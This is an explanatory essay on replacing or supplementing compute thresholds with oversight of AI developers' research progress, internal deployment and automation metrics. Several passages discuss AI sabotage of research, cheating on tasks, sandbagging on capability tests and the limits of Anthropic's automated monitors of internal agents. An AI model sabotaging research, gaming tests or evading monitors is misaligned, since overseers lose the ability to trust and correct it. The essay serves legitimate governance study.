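# Overseeing AI developers through their research progress and internal systems instead of their computing power

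## What compute thresholds measure and what they miss

Governments that want to regulate the most capable AI systems must first decide which companies and models their rules cover. Since 2023, most lawmakers have used compute thresholds, which cover a model once its developer has used more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations to train it. Another approach is to examine how fast the developer's research is moving, how much of that work AI systems now do, and what the company's unreleased models can do.

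A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each counted here as one addition or one multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Thresholds are one tool of compute-based oversight, which means finding and regulating AI development through chips, data centres and training compute. Export controls on advanced chips are another.

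Internal deployment means a developer using its own model inside the company, either before releasing it or without ever releasing it. AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development work that people used to do. A developer can do both at once by having an unreleased model work on building its successor, and outsiders may hear of it only if the developer tells them.

### How a threshold works

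A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training begins, because it has already chosen two quantities. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model that training sets. The other is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The standard estimate multiplies them together and then by six:

C = 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the way a neural network learns. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter should change afterwards costs about twice as much, so another four. (Some models switch on only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and for those N is the number in use.)

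Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the amount of text that leading models used at the time of Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and this model is well above it. US state laws use 10^26 FLOP, almost three times this model's training compute.

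One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by how long they ran. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models describe both this method and one based on the model's architecture. An Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, the model above would need some 190,000 chip-weeks, or 20,000 chips for nine and a half weeks. Chips never run at full speed in training, and at 40 per cent of full speed the run would take about 24 weeks. A cloud company that rents out the chips can make this calculation without knowing anything about the model, which matters for the argument over verification.

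Once the compute estimate exceeds the EU's threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and requires the developer to test it and report incidents. The developer may try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the model is harmless. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that the developer notify the Commission when it commits resources to the main training run, well before the model is finished.

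### The case for counting

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this arrangement. Part of its argument is practical, since training compute is a single number that is easy to calculate before the model exists, so a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, during training. A compute threshold also exempts small organisations. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, which they call optimistic, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in computing and one of 10^26 about $70 million, more than universities and most start-ups spend.

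A developer can stay under a compute threshold by training with less compute, but with the same methods it gets a weaker and presumably less dangerous model. If the threshold were a benchmark score, the developer could deliberately do badly on the benchmark and keep the capability. Compute is also hard to hide from whoever owns the data centre, and the owner can confirm the total without learning how the model works.

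Training compute is linked to danger through a model's loss and capabilities. More compute lowers loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so regularly that researchers describe the relationship with scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier because people can misuse them for worse things and will rely on them more.

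Training compute is only loosely linked to capability, and capability to risk. Capability can jump while loss declines smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, gives the example of arithmetic in early versions of GPT-3, where smaller models scored close to zero but models scored far above chance from about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but with a sum, what usually matters is whether the whole answer is right. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm with it and how well a society can absorb an attack. Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is a very crude proxy for risk.

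They therefore argue that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter, picking out the models that deserve a closer look. What the developer must then do should depend on tests of what each model can do. They also point to similar filters elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although reaching that number doesn't itself make a platform harmful.

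The obvious alternatives to compute do poorly when Heim and Koessler apply the same tests to them. In the table, "effective compute" means the amount of training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older algorithms.

| | Training compute | Tests of capability | Effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracks risk | Crudely | More closely, still imperfectly | As well as the performance measure behind it |
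| Easy to measure | Yes | No; absence of a capability is hard to prove | No; experts disagree on the performance measure |
| Hard to game | Fairly | No; a developer can pick its tests or underperform | Depends on the performance measure |
| Known before training | Yes, as an estimate | No, only as an unreliable forecast | No, only as an unreliable forecast |
| Outsiders can check it | Yes, without trade secrets | With difficulty | With difficulty |
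| Rises with the developer's spending | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Measures of research progress are likely to share most of the defects listed in the two right-hand columns, so anyone who proposes to watch research instead of compute should examine those defects closely.

Not everyone accepts this defence. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that thresholds are shortsighted because the relation between compute and risk is neither stable nor one-directional. The AI company Cohere, in its policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds*, divides her critique into two claims, that compute is not the same as capability and that it is not the same as risk. Heim and Koessler accept most of Hooker's premises but reply that she misjudges what thresholds are for. The remaining disagreement is about whether a crude proxy is good enough for deciding which developers to examine more closely.

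I̶t depends on which mistakes the filter makes.

The developer of a harmless model above the compute threshold has to do some paperwork, though in the EU it can argue for an exemption. But regulators may not look any further at a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model on other grounds, such as its number of users, but it has to know about the model first.

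Outsiders could verify compute, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing threshold regimes all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. Developers also have a motive to understate the figures. Toner and Fist, summing up workshops that two Washington research centres held on frontier AI rules, recall that when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, many customers split large payments into smaller ones. They expected strict requirements tied to compute to prompt equally creative accounting.

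### Better algorithms and the drift of a fixed line

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, through better model designs, better training methods and better use of data. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to a different level of capability each year. If efficiency improves by a factor g every year, a capability that once cost C₀ costs, after t years,

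C(t) = C₀ / g^t

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today is exactly at the threshold in US state laws. If training efficiency triples each year, the same capability would take 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, two years later. That is a ninth of the US threshold and just above the European one. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it would take 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is far below both.

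| Yearly efficiency gain | Cost after one year (FLOP) | Cost after two years (FLOP) | Time until cost falls below 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold (doubling every nine months) | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 30 months |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |

Nobody knows very precisely which row is right. The nine-month doubling is the estimate in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models from many different tests on one scale, estimates a fourfold or fivefold yearly gain at the frontier of capability, depending on which generation of Meta's Llama models it uses for calibration. The 95 per cent intervals run from twofold to tenfold with one generation and from no gain to tenfold with the other.

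The efficiency gain also seems to depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. In its experiments at very small scale, around 10^15 FLOP, the gain over an older type of network was only about eightfold. Most of the missing improvement appears when the calculation includes innovations that help only in large runs, which brings the total to roughly 3,360-fold. Using a single g is therefore a simplification. If the finding holds, regulators should distrust efficiency figures from small experiments, because they would make a threshold look more durable than it is.

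Heim and Koessler see a difficulty with lowering the threshold every year. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, because a given capability needs less compute, but they also put that capability within reach of many more developers. A lower threshold would then cover start-ups and academics whom it was meant to spare. Cheaper chips also widen access, since the computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. And if experience shows that models of a certain size are harmless, the threshold should rise. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, with periodic review. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed it at 10^25 in September 2026.

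Effective compute would correct for drift in principle. Heim and Koessler think it suits companies' internal use but advise regulators against using it for now, because experts have not agreed how to measure it and outsiders would need proprietary information to do so. This is awkward for compute-based oversight, because the companies a threshold is meant to cover hold the information needed to tell how quickly it is becoming outdated.

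### Compute spent after pretraining

Developers first pretrain a large language model on a huge body of text. They then refine it in post-training, using selected examples or rewarding good answers. When people use the model, each answer takes further computation, called inference.

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. When they wrote, refining a model typically took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also did not want developers to have to measure everything again after each small adjustment. The EU counts compute used for all activities meant to improve the model before release, including generating synthetic training data. Neither approach accounts for how much a small amount of well-used compute can improve a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can improve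 a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

The most prominent case came a year later with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 on less compute than its immediate predecessor, the first such drop in the series. Training compute had grown about a hundredfold with each earlier generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that pretraining GPT-5 would have taken around 10^27 FLOP if it had followed that pattern.

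Post-training had changed. From about September 2024, developers learned to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and found that extra compute at this stage greatly improved performance. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance to about a tenth. In its example, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. The dollar figures are rough, the tenfold estimate rests on limited data and varies with the test, and OpenAI has not confirmed the totals.

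A compute threshold that fell between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have covered only GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at coding, search and much else.

Heim and Koessler had predicted that post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of compute growth. A tenfold saving doesn't refute them, because a generation had meant a hundredfold increase in compute, which makes tenfold only half a generation. They had also suggested that regulators allow a margin of about a factor of ten for such improvements, but that is the entire gap between the European and American thresholds. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon be a large share of the total. In September 2025, it thought GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

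Compute thresholds can also miss large changes to existing models. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines say that a company that significantly changes someone else's model becomes responsible for it as its provider. The Commission assumes a change is significant if it takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 1.2 × 10^25. A company could therefore spend 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP changing that model, more than the EU threshold for an entire new model, and the Commission would not assume the change was significant.

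Compute thresholds do not count inference, the computation a model performs when it runs. Ansari finds that the EU Act, the revoked US executive order that introduced the 10^26 figure, and the emerging British rules attach no obligations to it. Yet a developer can raise performance by letting a model think longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. He offers these numbers as an illustration and reports no experiment behind them, so the hundredfold gap is only a possibility to guard against.

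Caputo considers extending oversight to inference by having cloud companies report any customer whose use of a model passes a set multiple of the compute that trained it. He acknowledges that ordinary commercial use also takes enormous amounts of compute. Over a popular model's life, inference can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. To tell a dangerous use from a busy customer service line, someone would have to look at what the customer is doing, which is much more intrusive than detecting a large training run.

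### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) studied students of up to 14 billion parameters and added up the compute for both training and running them. Students trained on a teacher's step-by-step reasoning gave the best accuracy for the compute used at both 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning, the main way to teach a small model such reasoning directly, typically did worse at these sizes and used substantially more compute. The study tested no larger students, so its results may not hold for models near the frontier.

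Models of that size are well below any threshold. By the 6ND estimate, training a model with 14 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth of the EU threshold.

The EU's broader definition counts the compute used to generate training data, but this adds very little to a distilled model's total. Producing a token takes only the first two of the six operations per parameter used in training. If a teacher with 400 billion parameters writes 100 billion tokens for its student, this takes about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^11, or 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. The teacher's abilities came from the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of its own training. Epoch AI leaves open whether that should count towards the student as well. Counting it would put almost any small model with a famous teacher over the threshold, but excluding it leaves out most of the computation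 that the student's abilities came from. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* drops distilled models from its data when it relates capability to the compute of the final training run.

Distillation is one reason capabilities spread beyond the companies that first achieve them. Epoch AI estimates in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A compute threshold can still alert regulators to the first model with a new capability, but it gives them little control over later models that reproduce it.

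### The use made of a model

A model's training-compute figure is fixed when training ends. It is the same whether the model sits unused on a server, answers questions from the public, or runs as ten thousand copies working on the developer's own research problems, though the risks in these situations are very different. The last is internal deployment to automate AI research, which can begin months before any customer sees the model, or even if no customer ever does.

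Training compute is also a poor measure of how much research a developer does. Most thresholds apply to the run that produces a particular model. According to Epoch AI, which relied on press reports, OpenAI used most of its computing capacity in 2024 for experiments rather than for such runs or for serving users. Epoch AI also put OpenAI's spending on research compute, including final runs, at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It derived these figures from leaked projections and considers them quite uncertain. If they are even roughly right, this spending nearly doubled in the same year that the training compute of OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5, went down, so a regulator who looked only at training compute would have wrongly concluded that research was shrinking.

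Caputo wrote early in 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs and some prominent researchers believed that good training text was running out. He called the highest capability that more pretraining alone could achieve the "pretraining frontier". If it turned out to be a real ceiling, he reasoned, many more companies would catch up with the leaders and then look for different ways past it. Regulators would no longer be able to predict new capabilities from compute or confine themselves to a handful of large firms. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, also objects on legal grounds that by sorting models on a single technical quantity, the EU departed from its own principle that law should be neutral between technologies.

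Caputo did not claim to know that the ceiling existed, and Epoch AI's expectation that growth in training compute will resume suggests otherwise. His account of what companies would do next has held up better. He thought they would try to turn computing power into innovation by automating research and development. They would use compute to run AI researchers, and discoveries would arrive at a fairly steady rate. If ideas became the main source of progress, he wrote, regulators might have to shift from tracking inputs such as compute to overseeing research and development, which is harder.

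Automated research could also make compute thresholds go out of date faster, because AI research produces better algorithms. If automation raised the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to sixfold, the compute needed for a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would fall below the European threshold in 15 months instead of 25. No source establishes that such an acceleration has happened or will happen. But how quickly a compute threshold goes out of date depends on the speed of research, which a regulator cannot determine from a count of FLOP.

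### Two kinds of alternative

A person who calls research monitoring an alternative to compute thresholds may mean that it should replace them or that it should supplement them. If it replaced them, lawmakers would drop the FLOP figure, and a company would come under oversight based on how its research is going, such as how fast its models improve or what share of the work AI does. As a supplement, research monitoring would leave the threshold in place as an easy way to find the companies that matter, and overseers would then look at those companies' research.

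Most of the critics lean toward keeping compute thresholds and adding other measures. Ansari calls thresholds necessary but insufficient. Toner and Fist would combine them with other criteria, such as scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, the cost of development or the number of users. Heim and Koessler wanted other measures alongside the threshold from the start, and saw a stronger case for them if compute became a worse guide to risk.

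Replacing compute thresholds with research monitoring is harder than supplementing them, because an overseer needs some access to a company to measure its research, and so must already have chosen that company for oversight. A threshold lets the overseer choose without such access, using a number the developer can calculate in advance. Supplementing the threshold keeps this advantage, but a developer that stays under the threshold through better algorithms, distillation or heavy use of inference would also escape the research monitoring.

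## Measuring how much of AI research is done by AI

If an overseer asks a company what share of its research AI does, the answer will depend a great deal on how the company counts. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics and expect people to use several together, because each has faults that others can partly make up for. Chan works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which researches AI policy.

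Some of the metrics measure how far automation has gone and how fast AI is improving. Others concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) start producing ten times as much code as the staff used to write. If the number of reviewers stays the same, the gap probably widens, even if the code is as good as before.

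### Fourteen metrics

The metrics fall into four groups by source: experiments on AI systems, surveys of staff, records of daily work, and facts about the organisation. Chan and colleagues rate each metric for feasibility and for sensitivity, which is roughly how much a company would mind others seeing the result.

| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments | 1. AI scores on tests of AI research work | High | Low |
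| | 2. Scores of AI alone, people alone and the two together | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | 3. Share of staged sabotage by AI that the company's checks catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating on a task | High | Low to moderate |
| | 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | 6. Staff views on how much AI helps them | High | Low |
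| | 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational records | 8. How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | 9. Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | 10. Real incidents of AI subverting research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisational data | 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
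| | 12. How the company divides its compute | Moderate to high | High |
| | 13. Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| | 14. What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Test scores and staff opinions are the easiest metrics to collect and publish, but they are some of the least direct evidence of what happens inside a company. The two most sensitive metrics, compute distribution and high-stakes decisions, give much more direct evidence. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some metrics, including these two, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

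### Tests and surveys

In a typical AI research test, a model has to repair real software, tune a machine-learning system or reproduce a published paper. Testers who know how long the tasks take a skilled person can also calculate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a chosen success rate, such as 50%. Anthropic runs a test of this kind on every model it releases. It gives its model, Claude, code that trains a small AI system, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

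Metrics 1 and 2 in the table, which both rely on such tests, can give early warning, since a model has to be capable of the work before a company can hand it over. Companies already publish such scores, though they can leave out the bad ones. Chan and colleagues see several weaknesses. Research has vaguer aims than a test, runs for longer and depends on what colleagues are doing. Test questions leak into training data, and scores change with the software that the testers put around the model. Most current tests also concentrate on software engineering, with little on choosing which idea to try. And once models get near-perfect scores, a test can't register further improvement. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench, which uses bug reports from real software projects, rose from low single digits to near-perfect in two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results,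 rose from about 20 per cent to near-perfect in fifteen months.

Staff surveys are just as easy to run. A company can ask its researchers how many hours AI saves them each week, or whether it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. Chan and colleagues warn that people may overrate a new tool at first and underrate it once they are used to it. They may also stop mentioning a task after AI takes it over, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them, and its own earlier research had found that people judge such things badly.

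### Time, decisions and money

Chan and colleagues propose software that monitors researchers' screens and sorts their time into writing code, designing experiments, prompting an AI assistant, and checking its output. They would count a shift from the first two activities to the last two as strong evidence of automation. The same record would also show how many hours people spend on oversight. Chan and colleagues rate feasibility as moderate because someone would have to write the software and employees may not want it on their computers. The data's sensitivity is low to moderate, and higher if the categories are detailed enough to reveal the company's priorities. An hour of reviewing AI output may take more effort than an hour of writing code, and the software would miss a researcher solving a problem on a walk. The figures can also shift for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a change in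 what the company is working on.

A log of hours would miss AI's influence on a few large decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, which team gets the compute, or whether to release a model. Chan and colleagues suggest covering these with a short questionnaire attached to the company's existing sign-off procedure. The people responsible would say whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. They would also say how crucial AI's part was and how they oversaw it. One difficulty is that the company must first define which decisions count. The answers would also be highly sensitive, because they would expose the company's strategy. They would be subjective, and researchers who worry about their reputations might play down how much they relied on AI. The questionnaire also would not show whether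 the decisions were good.

Compute distribution is the metric closest to existing compute-based oversight. It is the share of a company's compute that goes to each of pretraining, post-training, experiments, evaluation, customers' use of its models and the company's own use of them. If internal use grew faster than customer use, that would suggest growing automation. If both rose together, the company might just be getting bigger. Developers already track compute closely for their own budgets, so the main difficulty is sorting it into categories, which may differ between companies. The split can also change because customer demand shifts or because one of the activities comes to need less compute. Companies guard these figures because they reveal both how much compute a developer has and how productively it uses it.

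Capital share is simpler:

capital share = research compute costs / total research spending × 100

Capital share is the percentage of a developer's total spending that goes to research compute, as opposed to salaries and everything else. If a developer spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on the rest, its capital share is 75 per cent. If it then doubles its compute spending and keeps other spending the same, the share rises to $12 billion out of $14 billion, or about 86 per cent. The share is easy to calculate and reveals less than a full breakdown of compute would. But it rises to the same 86 per cent whether the extra $6 billion paid for AI agents doing research, for one larger training run, or for the same chips at a higher price. Chan and colleagues suggest reading it together with compute distribution, which could at least distinguish agents from training runs.

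### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. To measure how much of the work AI performs, Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, using a scale from Epoch AI.

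The scale has six automation levels, from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main ones. At AL0, AI has no part in the task. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI can do large portions of the task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), AI can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI works with no person involved.

If a training run keeps slowing down, a researcher at AL3 might tell the model to check the memory use and, after looking at the result, ask it to rewrite a particular function. At AL4, the researcher would ask the model to find and fix the cause, and would monitor its work. At AL5, the system would notice the slowdown, work out the cause, and test and install a fix without anyone asking.

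Anthropic rated its work from internal records, including documents and Slack messages. The share of its AI research and development at AL4 rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent by August 2026. By then, more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area that had reached AL5, so at least 64 per cent must have been at AL3.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. It's hard to tell whether any error would make the ratings too high or too low. A model might overrate its own work. Relying on written records might also inflate the ratings, since agents produce long logs while researchers' conversations over lunch go unrecorded. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators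 monitor figures like these.

The rise from 1 to 26 per cent is also less informative than it looks. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved many of them to AL4 at once. The index would then jump, even though the time researchers saved on each task might have barely changed. AI could also get much faster at tasks that stay within AL3, which would barely change the index. This is a reason for caution about extrapolations such as Benjamin Todd's, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Todd extended Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

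### Agents, monitoring and safety compute

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out, usually within seconds. In more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked a little over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examined the agents' activity afterwards. It flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to people.

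Business Today reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts were flagged. If this refers to the same 100,000 transcripts, the agents were producing 50 to 100 million a week, and people looked at about one in a million or one in two million of them through this channel. This may be adequate if the automatic stages catch what matters. The block rate doesn't show whether they do, because a monitor would block very little either if it missed most bad behaviour or if the agents behaved well. Staged sabotage, Metric 3 in the table, would help distinguish these two cases because the company would know how many attempts there were to catch.

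Anthropic measured its use of compute over a sample week, 13 to 20 July. About 6 per cent of the compute for AI research went to safety work. Within the part that AI itself drove, the safety share was about 12 per cent. Anthropic calls both estimates conservative. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic also cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computation as training a frontier model, so the 6 per cent should not be read as the safety share of Anthropic's research effort. Repeated measurements would be more useful than this single week, because a fall from 6 to 3 per cent over a year would be worth asking about even if the level itself is hard to interpret.

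### OpenAI's research intern

Earlier in September, OpenAI had published its own account of automating research, *Research acceleration*, which Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

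AI's share of research depends partly on how much human direction AI agents need. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so the agents must have completed fewer than half of all attempted tasks of that length on their own.

OpenAI's intern and Anthropic's AL4 sound similar and may be, but the companies' figures can't be used to tell which has automated more. One company counted interventions in tasks of a certain length, while the other had a model rate its work records. Chan and colleagues expected this problem and wanted standard definitions before anyone compares companies.

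### Four quantities that people confuse

Reports about automation often switch between four measures: the share of code that AI writes, the share of tasks it performs, the output of each employee, and research acceleration, which is how much faster AI advances because AI is used in the research. These measures can differ greatly within one company.

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much work people have stopped doing. If an engineer writes 20 lines a day and starts having AI add another 80, the AI share rises from zero to 80 per cent, but the engineer still writes as much as before. The added lines may be essential, or they may be tests that nobody would otherwise have written. Even three months later, the share of tasks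 at AL4 was much lower, at 26 per cent, presumably because research includes much besides writing code, and because AI can write all the code for a task that a person directs closely.

Output per person is a separate measure. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The poll at least asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway, whereas the code count isn't limited to such projects.

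Measuring AI's contribution by the human work it replaces can overstate how much it speeds up research. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude made over 800 fixes in April that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years, so by this measure Claude did four person-years of work in a month. But Anthropic presents it as work that wouldn't have been done otherwise, so the fixes didn't bring its next model forward by four years, and probably not by even four weeks.

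### From faster tasks to faster research

Even when AI speeds up work that people would certainly have done, the whole project speeds up by less. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Suppose a project takes 100 days of staff time and AI makes 80 of those days' work ten times faster. The 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay as they were, so the project now takes 28 days, and 100/28 is about 3.6. In general,

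S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where S is the overall speed-up, p is the share of the original time that AI affects and s is how many times faster it makes that part. With p at 0.8, S can never exceed 5, however fast the AI is, because the other 20 days remain. Those 20 days also make up 71 per cent of the shortened project, so the staff will feel that nearly all their time goes into the part that AI can't do. Anthropic says it has run into this itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

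AI research also depends on experiments, which take up chips for hours or weeks. Suppose the same project involves another 100 days of waiting for experiments, and the company gets no additional chips. The project used to take 200 days and now takes 128, so the overall speed-up is only about 1.6.

| Share of staff work made ten times faster | Speed-up of staff work | Speed-up of the whole project, with equal time spent waiting for experiments |
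| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 10 | 1.8 |

The equal split between work and waiting is an assumption, as is the constant waiting time. Researchers can do other things while an experiment runs, and AI might pick better experiments or reduce the computing they need. If AI halved the time experiments spend on the chips, the project in the first row would take 78 days, a speed-up of about 2.6. Anthropic's test with the training code shows that AI can find reductions of this kind, at least on a small model. A 52-fold improvement is unlikely in a developer's main training code, which its best engineers have already worked to improve.

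Fixed compute hardly matters if more thinking by staff can replace many of the experiments. Chan and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu, who argue that staff work and compute are complements in frontier experiments, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. The table assumes an extreme form of this.

Anthropic's index can't go directly into the formula, because p is a share of time and the index is a share of work rated by level. But suppose that the two are equal, and that work at AL4 goes ten times faster. If AI saves no time on work at AL3, the 26 per cent of work at AL4 speeds up staff work by a factor of 1.3. If the 64 per cent of work at AL3 goes twice as fast, the factor becomes 2.2. With waiting time included, these figures fall to 1.1 and 1.4. The same index value therefore fits a company that AI has barely accelerated and one whose staff get through more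 than twice as much work. To tell them apart, an overseer would need to know how much time AI saves at each level, which the index doesn't include.

Chan and colleagues describe a further problem. AI might do nearly all of the research while one human activity, such as choosing the direction, limits the overall pace. The metrics would then show high automation and little acceleration. If AI learned to do that activity too, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics hardly moved. For example, if AI makes 95 per cent of staff work a hundred times faster, staff work overall goes about 17 times faster. Automating the remaining 5 per cent as well raises this to 100, a sixfold increase. With fixed compute and the same waiting time as before, however, the project's speed-up would only rise from 1.9 to 2.0. The risk of a sudden jump therefore depends largely on whether compute limits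 research, which a regulator could investigate.

Anthropic has some evidence on how close AI is to choosing the direction of research. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion. It preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 51 per cent of the time, and that of Mythos Preview 64 per cent. Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the person chose badly, so the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, but they are still useful for comparing models. In another experiment, AI agents worked on the open safety problem of getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one reliably.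 In a week, two researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

### Has automation made progress faster?

Well before anyone had good data, researchers disagreed about whether automating AI research would accelerate progress. Chan and colleagues cite Erdil and Barnett, who argue that automation would probably not do so by itself, and Eth and Davidson, who explore how better software could produce better AI researchers, which could then improve the software further in an accelerating loop.

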